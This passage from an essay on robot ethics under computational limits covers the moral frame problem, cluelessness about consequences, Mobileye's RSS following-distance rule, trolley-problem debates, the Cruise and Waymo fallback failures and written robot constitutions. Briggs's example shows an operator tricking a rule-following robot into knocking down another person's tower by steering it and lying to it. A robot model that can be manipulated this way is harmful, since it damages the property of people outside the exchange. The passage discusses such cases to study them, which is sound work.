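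A real computer has finite memory, so a program that runs long enough without stopping must return to an earlier state and repeat itself. A larger computer could detect the repetition, given enough time. For actual robots, undecidability is therefore an extreme case of prediction requiring too much computation.

### The argument from relevance

1. A robot can follow a moral rule only if it recognises the facts that determine how the rule applies.
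2. Almost any fact might turn out to matter, and the robot can't check them all in time.
3. Therefore, a robot cannot reliably follow moral rules.

Briggs's *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* illustrates the moral version of the frame problem with an example so simple that the ethics is trivial. A robot stands in a room with coloured towers of soda cans. Its one moral rule is not to knock down a tower that doesn't belong to its operator, and it knows that the red tower belongs to someone else.

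When the operator says "Knock down the red tower", the robot refuses, so the operator steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight. The robot then knocks down the tower of cans because it has no rule connecting "go straight" with "knock down". Its programmer can add that rule, but the robot could still be tricked if the red tower is hidden behind another one or a neighbouring tower topples into it. If the robot can also throw, move and repaint things, the number of possible tricks grows rapidly. A robot that tried to check all of them before moving would run out of time, like Dennett's R1D1, which is still calculating when a bomb goes off.

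A robot that simulates its actions, as Winfield's consequence engine does, can avoid much of this. The programmer doesn't have to list the ways a tower could fall, because the simulation covers them as far as its physics is accurate. The robot only has to check whether the red tower is still standing at the end. Checking the predicted result for a short list of harms is far easier than examining every consequence for relevance.

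But the robot can't learn who owns the cans by simulating how they fall, and Briggs's operator starts lying to it. He says the robot's sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green, and the robot believes him. Briggs then imagines a version that trusts its own sensors, so the operator claims that the owner has given him the tower. The next version stops believing anyone who has given it an unethical order. This defeats the liar, but it also makes the robot useless to an honest person who forgot which tower was which.

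Briggs concludes that the robot needs to model what people believe and intend. Before it judges an operator malicious, it should establish that he knows the rule, knows that his order would break it and still wants the order carried out. The robot could ask, but it would then have to judge whether the answers are honest. Briggs sees no reason in principle why the problem can't be solved, but thinks a solution may be far off. The example is good evidence that a correct moral rule isn't enough, even in a very simple world, but it doesn't show how often a well-designed robot would be fooled.

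### What relevance implies for moral rules

Horgan and Timmons (2009), in *What Does the Frame Problem Tell us About Moral Normativity?*, argue that people can master morality without knowing a complete set of exceptionless principles, and that there may be no such set. They reason that people usually notice what matters in a situation without searching through everything they know, and they think this ability can't consist in applying programmable rules to explicit descriptions of the facts.

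Suppose a household robot has the rule "Never block a doorway". The rule needs an exception for keeping a toddler away from a fire, and an exception to that exception if the doorway is the toddler's way out. If Horgan and Timmons are right, no finite list of exceptions will be complete.

Horgan and Timmons's argument is a serious objection to building a robot entirely from explicit moral rules. It is weaker against trained networks, which can respond to many features at once without storing a principle about each. A computer runs the network by following exact instructions, but these specify how to multiply numbers rather than how to treat doorways. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a network that learns to respond to morally relevant features.

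Incomplete rules can still be reliable. If "Never block a doorway" gives the wrong answer once in a million trips, a robot that follows it can still meet a demanding standard. The argument shows that engineers can't prove reliability by inspecting a list of principles. They have to measure how often exceptions occur where people will use the robot, just as they would for a trained network.

### The argument from unknowable consequences

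1. An action is right only if its total consequences, for all time, are at least as good as those of any alternative.
2. Consequences that nobody can foresee usually make up most of the total.
3. Therefore, nobody can reliably tell which action is right, and neither can a robot.

Lenman (2000), in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, directs this argument at consequentialism in general. He imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany, about 2,100 years ago, who spares the life of a pregnant woman. Sparing her seems obviously good, but if she was a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler, it contributed to an enormous disaster that nobody at the time could have predicted.

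Even minor choices can have such effects. If a household robot blocks a corridor and delays somebody by half a minute, it may change when a couple conceive a child, and so which child they have. That child's descendants will affect other people for as long as there are people. A longer planning horizon or a faster computer would not help the robot predict these effects in practice.

The usual reply uses expected value. Divide the value of an action into foreseeable effects $F$ and unforeseeable effects $U$. The robot should choose action $A$ over action $B$ if

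$$F_A+\mathbb{E}[U_A]\;>\;F_B+\mathbb{E}[U_B]$$

If the robot has no more reason to expect good surprises from one action than from the other, the expected value of $U$ is the same for both and cancels out when they are compared, so the foreseeable effects determine which action has the higher expected value.

Suppose preventing a burn is worth 1 unit, and the difference in long-run effects between preventing it and not preventing it follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1,000 units. Preventing the burn would turn out better over the whole of history about 50.04% of the time, so by that measure the robot is hardly more reliable than a coin toss. But it still has a good reason to prevent the burn, because the expected benefit is 1 unit.

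Lenman doubts that we can assume the unknown effects cancel, because having no evidence about two possibilities doesn't entitle us to treat them as equally likely. He also thinks that the remaining reason would be far too weak. If commanders planning the D-Day landings had no idea which of two plans would work better, the fact that one would break a dog's leg would hardly seem important. Yet our ordinary reasons for not hurting people seem strong.

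In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) distinguishes simple from complex cluelessness. In simple cluelessness, for every way an action might lead to disaster, there is an equally plausible way the alternative might. Delaying someone might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might letting him pass. Greaves argues that it is reasonable to treat these possibilities as cancelling out. In complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons to expect one action to have better long-run effects and others to expect worse, with no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is giving to charity. Saving lives in a poor country may affect its population size and politics for generations, and people can argue about whether those effects are good.

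On this distinction, a single trip with the pan is mostly a case of simple cluelessness, and the expected-value reply works. Deciding to put the same policy into ten million homes is different. If every robot steps in whenever a child is about to bump into something, children may suffer fewer injuries or may grow up less careful. These effects would run in the same direction in all the homes, so there is no reason to think they cancel out. Complex cluelessness is therefore mainly a problem for the people who design and sell robots, and improving the robots' own predictions would do little to solve it.

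The argument applies equally to people, and to a robot that stands still, since standing still also has unforeseeable effects. It therefore can't show that robots are less reliable than people, though it could show that nobody can measure reliability by whether actions are "right in their total consequences".

### People are bounded too

People also make moral choices with little time and poor forecasts. In *Moral Satisficing*, Gigerenzer (2010) argues that they mostly rely on simple rules of thumb instead of maximising anything, and that how well a rule works depends on the surroundings. One such rule is to keep the default. In countries that presume consent to organ donation, nearly everyone counts as a donor, while in countries where people have to sign up, often only a minority do. The default may explain this difference better than people's moral principles do.

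This is a good answer to anyone who demands perfect foresight from robots, but it doesn't show that their shortcuts are good ones, because a simple rule that saves computation can also produce an atrocity. One of Gigerenzer's examples is a German police battalion in occupied Poland in 1942. Its commander offered about 500 men the chance to opt out of massacring Jewish villagers, and only about a dozen did so at once. Gigerenzer suggests that many of the others followed a rule of not breaking ranks.

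Robots also fail in different ways from people. A person who can't assess a stranger's finances can usually still tell that a toddler is about to run, but a robot may not. Robots that share a policy may all make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas careless people's mistakes vary from day to day. Because people are limited too, comparing robots with them is fairer than comparing robots with a perfect predictor, but someone still has to measure how often robots and people cause harm.

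### Standards and procedures

The cost and cluelessness arguments both rest on the premise that a robot must apply the correct moral theory each time it acts. Bales (1971), in *Act-Utilitarianism*, distinguishes an account of what makes actions right from a procedure for choosing them. A theory can be true as an account of right action even if nobody can use it to decide what to do. Similarly, the best route to the hospital is the fastest one, but a driver who stopped to compare every route would arrive later than one who took the main road.

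In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) describes a husband who spends money on an extra visit to his lonely wife, though the money might do more good if he gave it to charity. A man who calculated every time might be a worse husband and do less good over his life. Railton argues that a consequentialist can therefore have good reason to develop habits and attachments that sometimes keep him from the best action.

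Engineers can use a demanding moral standard to choose a robot's policy, and the robot can then follow that policy without doing any moral calculation. As in Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, the engineers choose beforehand and without a deadline, which greatly weakens the objection that moral calculation takes too much computation.

But the engineers who choose the robot's policy have to predict how it will perform in homes they have never seen. If they misjudge how often children hide behind tables, the robot will follow a badly chosen procedure without error. They also face complex cluelessness, because they must choose between policies whose long-run effects they can't weigh. Even under the best available policy, the robot will sometimes do something that its engineers would call wrong if they watched a recording afterwards.

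## Rules, limits on operation and handing decisions to people

If a robot can't reliably choose well between harms, its designers can try to keep it out of situations where it would have to choose. Safety layers reportedly keep 1X's NEO from picking up hot things, so it doesn't have to predict anything to avoid the hardest choice in our example, whom to burn with a hot pan. Someone else then has to carry the pan. Waymo similarly lets its taxis carry passengers only in cities it has already mapped.

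Designers can give a robot fixed rules that keep it at a safe distance from people, and they can let it ask a person for help when the rules don't cover a situation. This still requires some prediction, because whoever writes a rule has to foresee where it will apply. The robot also has to recognize when it has reached a situation that the rule doesn't fit.

### A safe distance in place of a forecast

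The best-known rules of this kind for cars are called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and come from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) present them as an alternative to proving safety by test driving, which would take far too many miles, as Kalra and Paddock also found. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues don't think a simulator solves this problem, because a new driving policy might do something odd that confuses human drivers, and a simulator that was accurate for the old policy might not reproduce their confusion.

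Suppose one car is following another. It could forecast how likely the driver ahead is to brake, but under RSS it doesn't try. It assumes that the driver may brake hard at any moment, and it keeps enough distance to stop in time even if it is speeding up when this happens and then brakes only moderately. The minimum distance is

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right]_+$$

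where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time and $a$ is its greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car promises to brake at a rate of at least $b_r$, and it assumes that the front car will brake at no more than $b_f$. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

Take two cars at 20 metres a second, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, and braking of 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front one. The rear car covers 10.4 metres while it responds and another 57.8 while it brakes. The front car stops within 25 metres, so the gap must be about 43 metres. Changing one number at a time shows what matters most:

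| Change | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| Response time of 0.4 seconds | 39 m |
| Instant response | 25 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 instead of 4 | 24 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 instead of 8 | 48 m |
| Front car may stop dead | 68 m |

Better brakes shorten the gap slightly more than an infinitely fast computer would.

Proving that the rule works doesn't require predicting far ahead. While the gap is longer than $d_{\min}$, the rule doesn't restrict the rear car. Once the gap becomes too short, the rear car must start braking within the response time $\rho$, and the formula guarantees that it can stop before it reaches the car ahead. It brakes until the gap is long enough again or it stops. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too short, so it covers the whole journey. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used theorem-proving software to confirm that a car obeying RSS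 doesn't collide with one ahead of it.

Each check takes fewer than 20 arithmetic operations, while one pass through our robot's network takes about $6\times10^{12}$. The car checks every other car separately and obeys the strictest result, so 30 cars require 30 checks. A planner that considered every combination of three possible moves by each of 30 drivers would face about 200 trillion cases. The rules save computation only in planning, because the car still has to detect the others and measure their speeds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent sensing systems to detect each object, in case one misses it.

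### What the rule still assumes about other people

The formula covers only the worst case that its numbers allow. If the front car brakes at 10 instead of 8, and the rear car responds as slowly and brakes as gently as the rule permits, the rear car will hit the front car at about 14 miles per hour. Assuming that any car might stop dead would prevent this, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that traffic couldn't then flow normally. They want regulators to choose the numbers. The rule would therefore still depend on a forecast of how hard people brake, but regulators would make that forecast once for all cars, before any of them drives.

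According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), the promise of zero accidents also requires all cars in traffic to follow the rules. A single car that obeys RSS among human drivers is guaranteed only not to cause an accident.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use different numbers for pedestrians. Someone standing in a residential street gets a margin of 50 centimetres, which assumes that she accelerates at no more than 2 metres per second squared, reacts within half a second and then stops. A small child might not stop, and if she kept accelerating at the same rate, she would cover a metre in the one second our robot needs to respond and lift the pan out of reach.

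On some roads, an autonomous car may assume that people on the pavement will stay there. If someone steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car isn't responsible for hitting them. Assigning responsibility this way is useful in court but much less useful in a kitchen, where parents want a robot not to burn their child at all, whoever is to blame.

RSS also requires cars to be careful where they can't see. Its designers reject the most cautious assumption, that every hidden spot contains someone moving at the worst possible speed, because it would make driving far too defensive. The car must therefore make a milder assumption about a child who may be behind a parked car. That assumption is a rough forecast of the kind that would have slowed the Waymo car in Santa Monica.

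Under RSS, a car must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another, and it may swerve only if it still obeys the rules toward everyone else. If the only way to miss one person is to endanger another, the car must brake and stay on course, even if swerving would hurt fewer people. This is a moral position, close to the "do no harm" principle that Lindner and colleagues studied, and the car can follow it without predicting who would be hurt worse.

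### The trolley debate

Some researchers think the public should decide what a car does in such cases. The best-known attempt to find out what people want is the Moral Machine, an online survey that Edmond Awad and colleagues at MIT based on the trolley problem. In each question a driverless car can't stop and must kill one of two groups. By 2018 they had collected about 40 million answers from 233 countries and territories. People mostly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences varied between regions.

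A smaller experiment suggests that such answers depend heavily on wording. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Scheutz and Malle asked 199 people about a runaway mine train with four miners on board. A repairman or a repair robot can send the train onto a side track, where it will kill one miner, and the collision will slow it enough to save the four. About 36% thought it wrong to divert the train and 16% thought it wrong not to, with no clear difference between the repairman and the robot.

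In an earlier version of the story, the one miner's death was a side effect of saving the others, not the means of doing it. In response to that version, 13% thought the robot was wrong to act and 30% thought it was wrong to do nothing. Scheutz and Malle suspect that the change from side effect to means explains the difference, but they note that the new version also put more stress on saving lives. Rewording one paragraph can reverse what people seem to want from a robot, so a survey of this kind is a weak basis for programming one.

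Several philosophers object to using trolley problems at all. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that a person at a switch decides alone and in a moment, while many people decide over months how a car should behave. They also argued that the dilemma leaves out legal and moral responsibility, which matters greatly to carmakers. Most important for our question, they pointed out that the person at the switch knows exactly what each choice will do, while a car has only estimates.

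Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 that the trolley dilemma's assumptions are hard to reconcile, since the car must have too little control to stop but enough to choose whom it hits. He would rather study ordinary situations, such as approaching a crosswalk with a poor view, because cars meet them constantly and every car with the same software handles them the same way. In a related argument that year, Heather Roff pointed out that a car chooses through something like a partially observable Markov decision process, so its designers express their values in the rewards for millions of small choices rather than in one decision about whom to kill.

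Uncertainty about who would die can change the decision. Suppose that diverting the mine train would certainly kill one person and save four others, who would otherwise die with probability $p$. Diverting it reduces expected deaths only if $4p>1$, which means $p$ must be above 0.25. People's answers to a question in which $p$ is 1 don't establish what they would want if $p$ were 0.3.

In 2020, Geoff Keeling gave what I think is the best defence of trolley problems. He accepts that cars will rarely face them, but argues that they can help us find principles that should also govern cases where the outcome is uncertain. A dilemma fixes every other fact, so we can judge whether, for example, a passenger's safety should count for more than a cyclist's. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner has to apply some answer to that question whenever the car passes a bicycle.

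Himmelreich's point about scale makes this defence stronger. To use invented figures, suppose a fleet passes cyclists a billion times a year. Passing close injures 20 cyclists a year, while leaving more room injures 5 cyclists and 10 people in oncoming cars. Each pass carries a tiny and uncertain risk, but the company can predict the yearly totals quite well. Its choice of policy is therefore much like a trolley problem, even though no single car ever faces one.

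The critics are therefore right that engineers shouldn't design a car around rare dilemmas or copy survey results into its software. But they don't show that engineers can avoid deciding how to weigh one person's risk against another's. RSS avoids part of this question by forbidding some trade-offs between people's risks, but forbidding them is also a decision about how to weigh those risks.

### When pulling over does the harm

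When no rule fits, a robot usually takes its fallback action. For driverless taxis this often means pulling over, which the industry calls reaching a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the phrase means only a stable stop, which doesn't guarantee minimal risk.

He reconstructs a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 from reports that Cruise, then General Motors's driverless-taxi company, had commissioned. A Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan had just started to move at a junction, and a woman was crossing against the signal on the far side.

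| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk. The Cruise car is moving at 5.5 mph and speeding up. |
| −5.3 | She leaves its lane. It is now moving at 13.5 mph. |
| −4.8 | Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but the software doesn't consider one. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her. |
| −0.8 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead. |
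| −0.25 | The software orders the car to brake and steer. |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact. |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over. |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet. |

The car sped up while she was in its lane because its software correctly predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time the car arrived. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down. Following this rule requires no prediction and would have left more time to respond to what came next. Braking as soon as she re-entered the lane would have avoided the impact.

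The fallback then made her injuries much worse. An engineering consultancy found three errors that led to it, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software didn't detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's location. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The car finally stopped because the software detected a spinning wheel, not because it had detected someone underneath.

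A fallback can also need an accurate world model. Pulling over is a good response to a scrape along the side but a terrible one if a person is under the wheels, so the software had to distinguish between the two. The car moved again a twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Further computation would have been worth the delay, because waiting would have blocked traffic for a few seconds and could have prevented most of the harm.

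Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote help after any detected collision. That rule would have worked here even though the software misjudged the impact, because it doesn't depend on the type of collision. He suspects that Cruise may have favoured quick pullovers because people had criticised its cars for blocking streets.

The people in the system also made mistakes. The remote staff could see and hear what had happened, but it was a bystander who called the emergency services, and the reports don't record a call from anyone working for Cruise. Twenty minutes after the crash, the company's response team still rated it as minor.

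### When every car asks for help at once

The opposite fallback, stopping and asking a person, failed in the same city two years later. On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and disabled many traffic lights. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes taxis that stopped mid-ride and stood in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

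When the power failed in San Francisco, Waymo's cars had a suitable rule for treating dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the power cut caused "a concentrated spike" in these requests. The staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

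Suppose a company's staff can answer 20 requests for help a minute from its cars and normally get 10. If a power cut raises this to 30, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After an hour there are 600 unanswered requests, and a car that asks for help must wait half an hour. A company that plans its staffing for unrelated problems will have too few people when one event affects the whole fleet.

The power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car without a connection can't contact a person for help. Stopping may be the safest action for one car but dangerous when a whole fleet does it. Axios warns that hundreds of frozen taxis could block emergency vehicles after an earthquake. Stanford CIS notes that some of the taxis in San Francisco were blocking each other, and that this is hard to resolve if the company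 treats each car as independent.

Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo had its cars pull over and park, and later announced an update that would let them cross dark junctions "more decisively". This moved some decisions from people back to the software, which seems reasonable for dark junctions because the cars had already crossed thousands of them. But Koopman told Insurance Journal that regulators should now require some proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. That is a fair demand, since a milder emergency had stopped so many of them.

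A person can help the household robot only if there is time for them to answer. A remote worker who answers in five seconds can check the kitchen before the robot lifts the pan. If a child starts running while the robot is carrying the pan, the worker will answer about four seconds too late.

### Written principles for robot models

A distance rule doesn't cover whether a robot should put a soft toy on a hot stove. Designers can address such cases by writing principles in ordinary language and putting them before every request to the vision-language model that directs the robot. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, call such a list of principles a constitution.

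Their ASIMOV benchmark tests whether this works. Some questions start from photographs taken by robots and people at work in homes and offices. One model suggests a dangerous change to the scene, such as adding a small child, and an image generator makes the change. The first model then writes instructions that would be good or bad in the new scene. Other questions come from US hospital injury records, and some pose moral dilemmas. The model under test must decide whether an instruction is undesirable or, if it has a constitution, whether the instruction violates it. The researchers compare its answers with people's votes.

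The model agreed with people 84.3% of the time when given the best constitution, which was made from rules that a language model wrote in response to the dangerous images. This constitution did better than human-written rules or no rules. The researchers also used a language model to improve rules by repeatedly finding a case in which a rule gives the wrong result and amending the rule to cover it. For example, "a robot may not injure a human being" would forbid life-saving surgery, so an amendment requires the robot to minimise harm. Amending one constitution in this way raised agreement from 68.7% to 80.6%.

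This is good evidence that written principles can improve a model's judgement, but even the best result differed from people's judgements on about one question in six. We can't use this as a failure rate for a household robot, because most instructions in a home are easier to judge than those in the test. The test also covers instructions, not movements. One of the generated constitutions includes the rule "I should move slowly and predictably when working near humans", which is good advice for carrying a pan, but the robot still has to work out where the child is and how slow is slow enough. Sermanet and colleagues say their constitutions aren't for uses that require safety guarantees.

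A later companion test from the same group uses decisions by robots and AIs in 824 works of science fiction. On this test, a constitution raised agreement from 79.4% to 95.8%. In September 2025 Google DeepMind released a new version of ASIMOV that adds video and covers rare dangers better. The higher score on science fiction may mean that dramatic moral choices are easier for models to judge than everyday hazards, although the questions differ too much for a firm comparison.

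Thinking longer also helps. Agreement rose when the model had to write out good and bad instructions before answering. But this takes more computation, and the small, fast models that suit robots may start with less knowledge about safety. A robot therefore needs some way to decide when thinking longer is worthwhile.

### Cheap rules and costly deliberation

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, base their proposal on contractualism, the theory that people should act on terms that everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. Working out those terms can take a lot of information and computation, so Levine and colleagues propose that an AI system use a rule that needs little computation in ordinary cases, and simulate a negotiation among the people affected only when a case is unusual and the stakes are moderate or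 high.

Suppose a household robot has the rule "Never open the lodger's bedroom door without permission". If it only needs to vacuum the room, it should follow the rule. If smoke is coming from under the door and the lodger doesn't answer, it should consider whether he would give permission if it could ask him, which he almost certainly would.

One way to score an agreement $x$ is to multiply everyone's gains from it, compared with having no agreement:

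$$\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Delta u_i(x)$$

If two people gain 4 units each, the product is 16. If one gains 9 and the other 1, the product is only 9, although the total gain is larger. The method therefore favours agreements that benefit everyone. The robot then picks the way of deciding, $m$, that gives the highest expected value of

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Delta u_i(x_m)-C(m,x_m)$$

where $x_m$ is the agreement it reaches by that method and $C$ is the cost of using it. This is close to Russell and Wefald's rule for when a program should stop computing.

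The formula fits the lodger's case better than the case of the robot that slips while carrying hot oil. If the oil will burn either the child or her grandfather, no choice at that moment leaves both better off. They might still agree beforehand, without knowing who will be standing where, that the robot should turn toward whoever would be hurt less. But the robot would have to store that agreement as a rule, because it couldn't simulate a negotiation while falling.

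Levine and colleagues tested four language models on 120 easy and 120 hard stories about AI assistants. In one hard story, a colleague is unreachable, and the assistant can save a project only by opening her private email archive. Models that followed rules did well on the easy stories and poorly on the hard ones. Models that always simulated a negotiation were nearly perfect on both but wrote the longest answers. When told to choose a method according to how unusual and serious the case was, the models remained highly accurate and wrote shorter answers on average than when they always simulated a negotiation.

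The experiment shows that language models can switch methods when told to, but its design favoured the proposal. The researchers set the correct answers themselves by asking what would benefit everyone. The right answer was to break the rule in every hard story and keep it in every easy one. A model that simulates an agreement for everyone's benefit should score well on this test. Some people would also say that the assistant should leave the private archive alone. A robot that makes exceptions whenever it thinks the owner would agree could misjudge the owner or be deceived by someone like Briggs's lying operator.

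### Recognising which case it is

The stories also gave the models almost all the information they needed, including how much money was at stake and how little harm breaking the rule would do. A robot has to work this out from its sensors. Judging the stakes is often the easier part, because a simple check for hot oil and a nearby child would identify most of the dangerous moments in our kitchen. Recognising that a situation is unusual is harder. In the power cut, Waymo's cars recognised the unusual junctions, but nobody was free to help. In the Cruise crash, help was available within seconds, but the software classified the collision as a familiar kind and carried on.

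To estimate how good the recognition has to be, suppose that one trip with the pan in 1,000 is unusual in a way that would lead to a burn if the robot followed its ordinary rules, and that the robot recognises 99% of these trips and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. In 100,000 trips it will miss one dangerous case, which nearly meets our standard of one failure in 109,000, provided that it handles every case it recognises correctly. It will also raise about 1,100 alarms, or about one a month at three trips a day, and only about 9% of them will be real. Most households could tolerate that. If the robot recognised only 90% of the dangerous cases, it would miss ten, and the failure rate would be about ten times too high.

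A 99% recognition rate measured in familiar homes may not hold in a new one. It is more dependable for the robot to check its own records for places it hasn't seen recently. It may be unable to detect a child hiding behind the table, but it can check whether its camera has seen the floor there in the past few seconds. The robot could treat a trip with a pan as ordinary only if it had seen that area. Otherwise, it could look first or leave the pan on the stove.

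The same check might have prevented the dragging in San Francisco. The Cruise software had tracked the woman for about 36 seconds before it started to lose track of her, when she was a few feet from the car. If the car had been required to account for everyone it had just lost track of before moving off, it would have stayed still, even though it had misjudged the collision. However, this check can't protect anyone from a danger the sensors have never registered, such as a glass door, because the robot would have no record of anything going missing.
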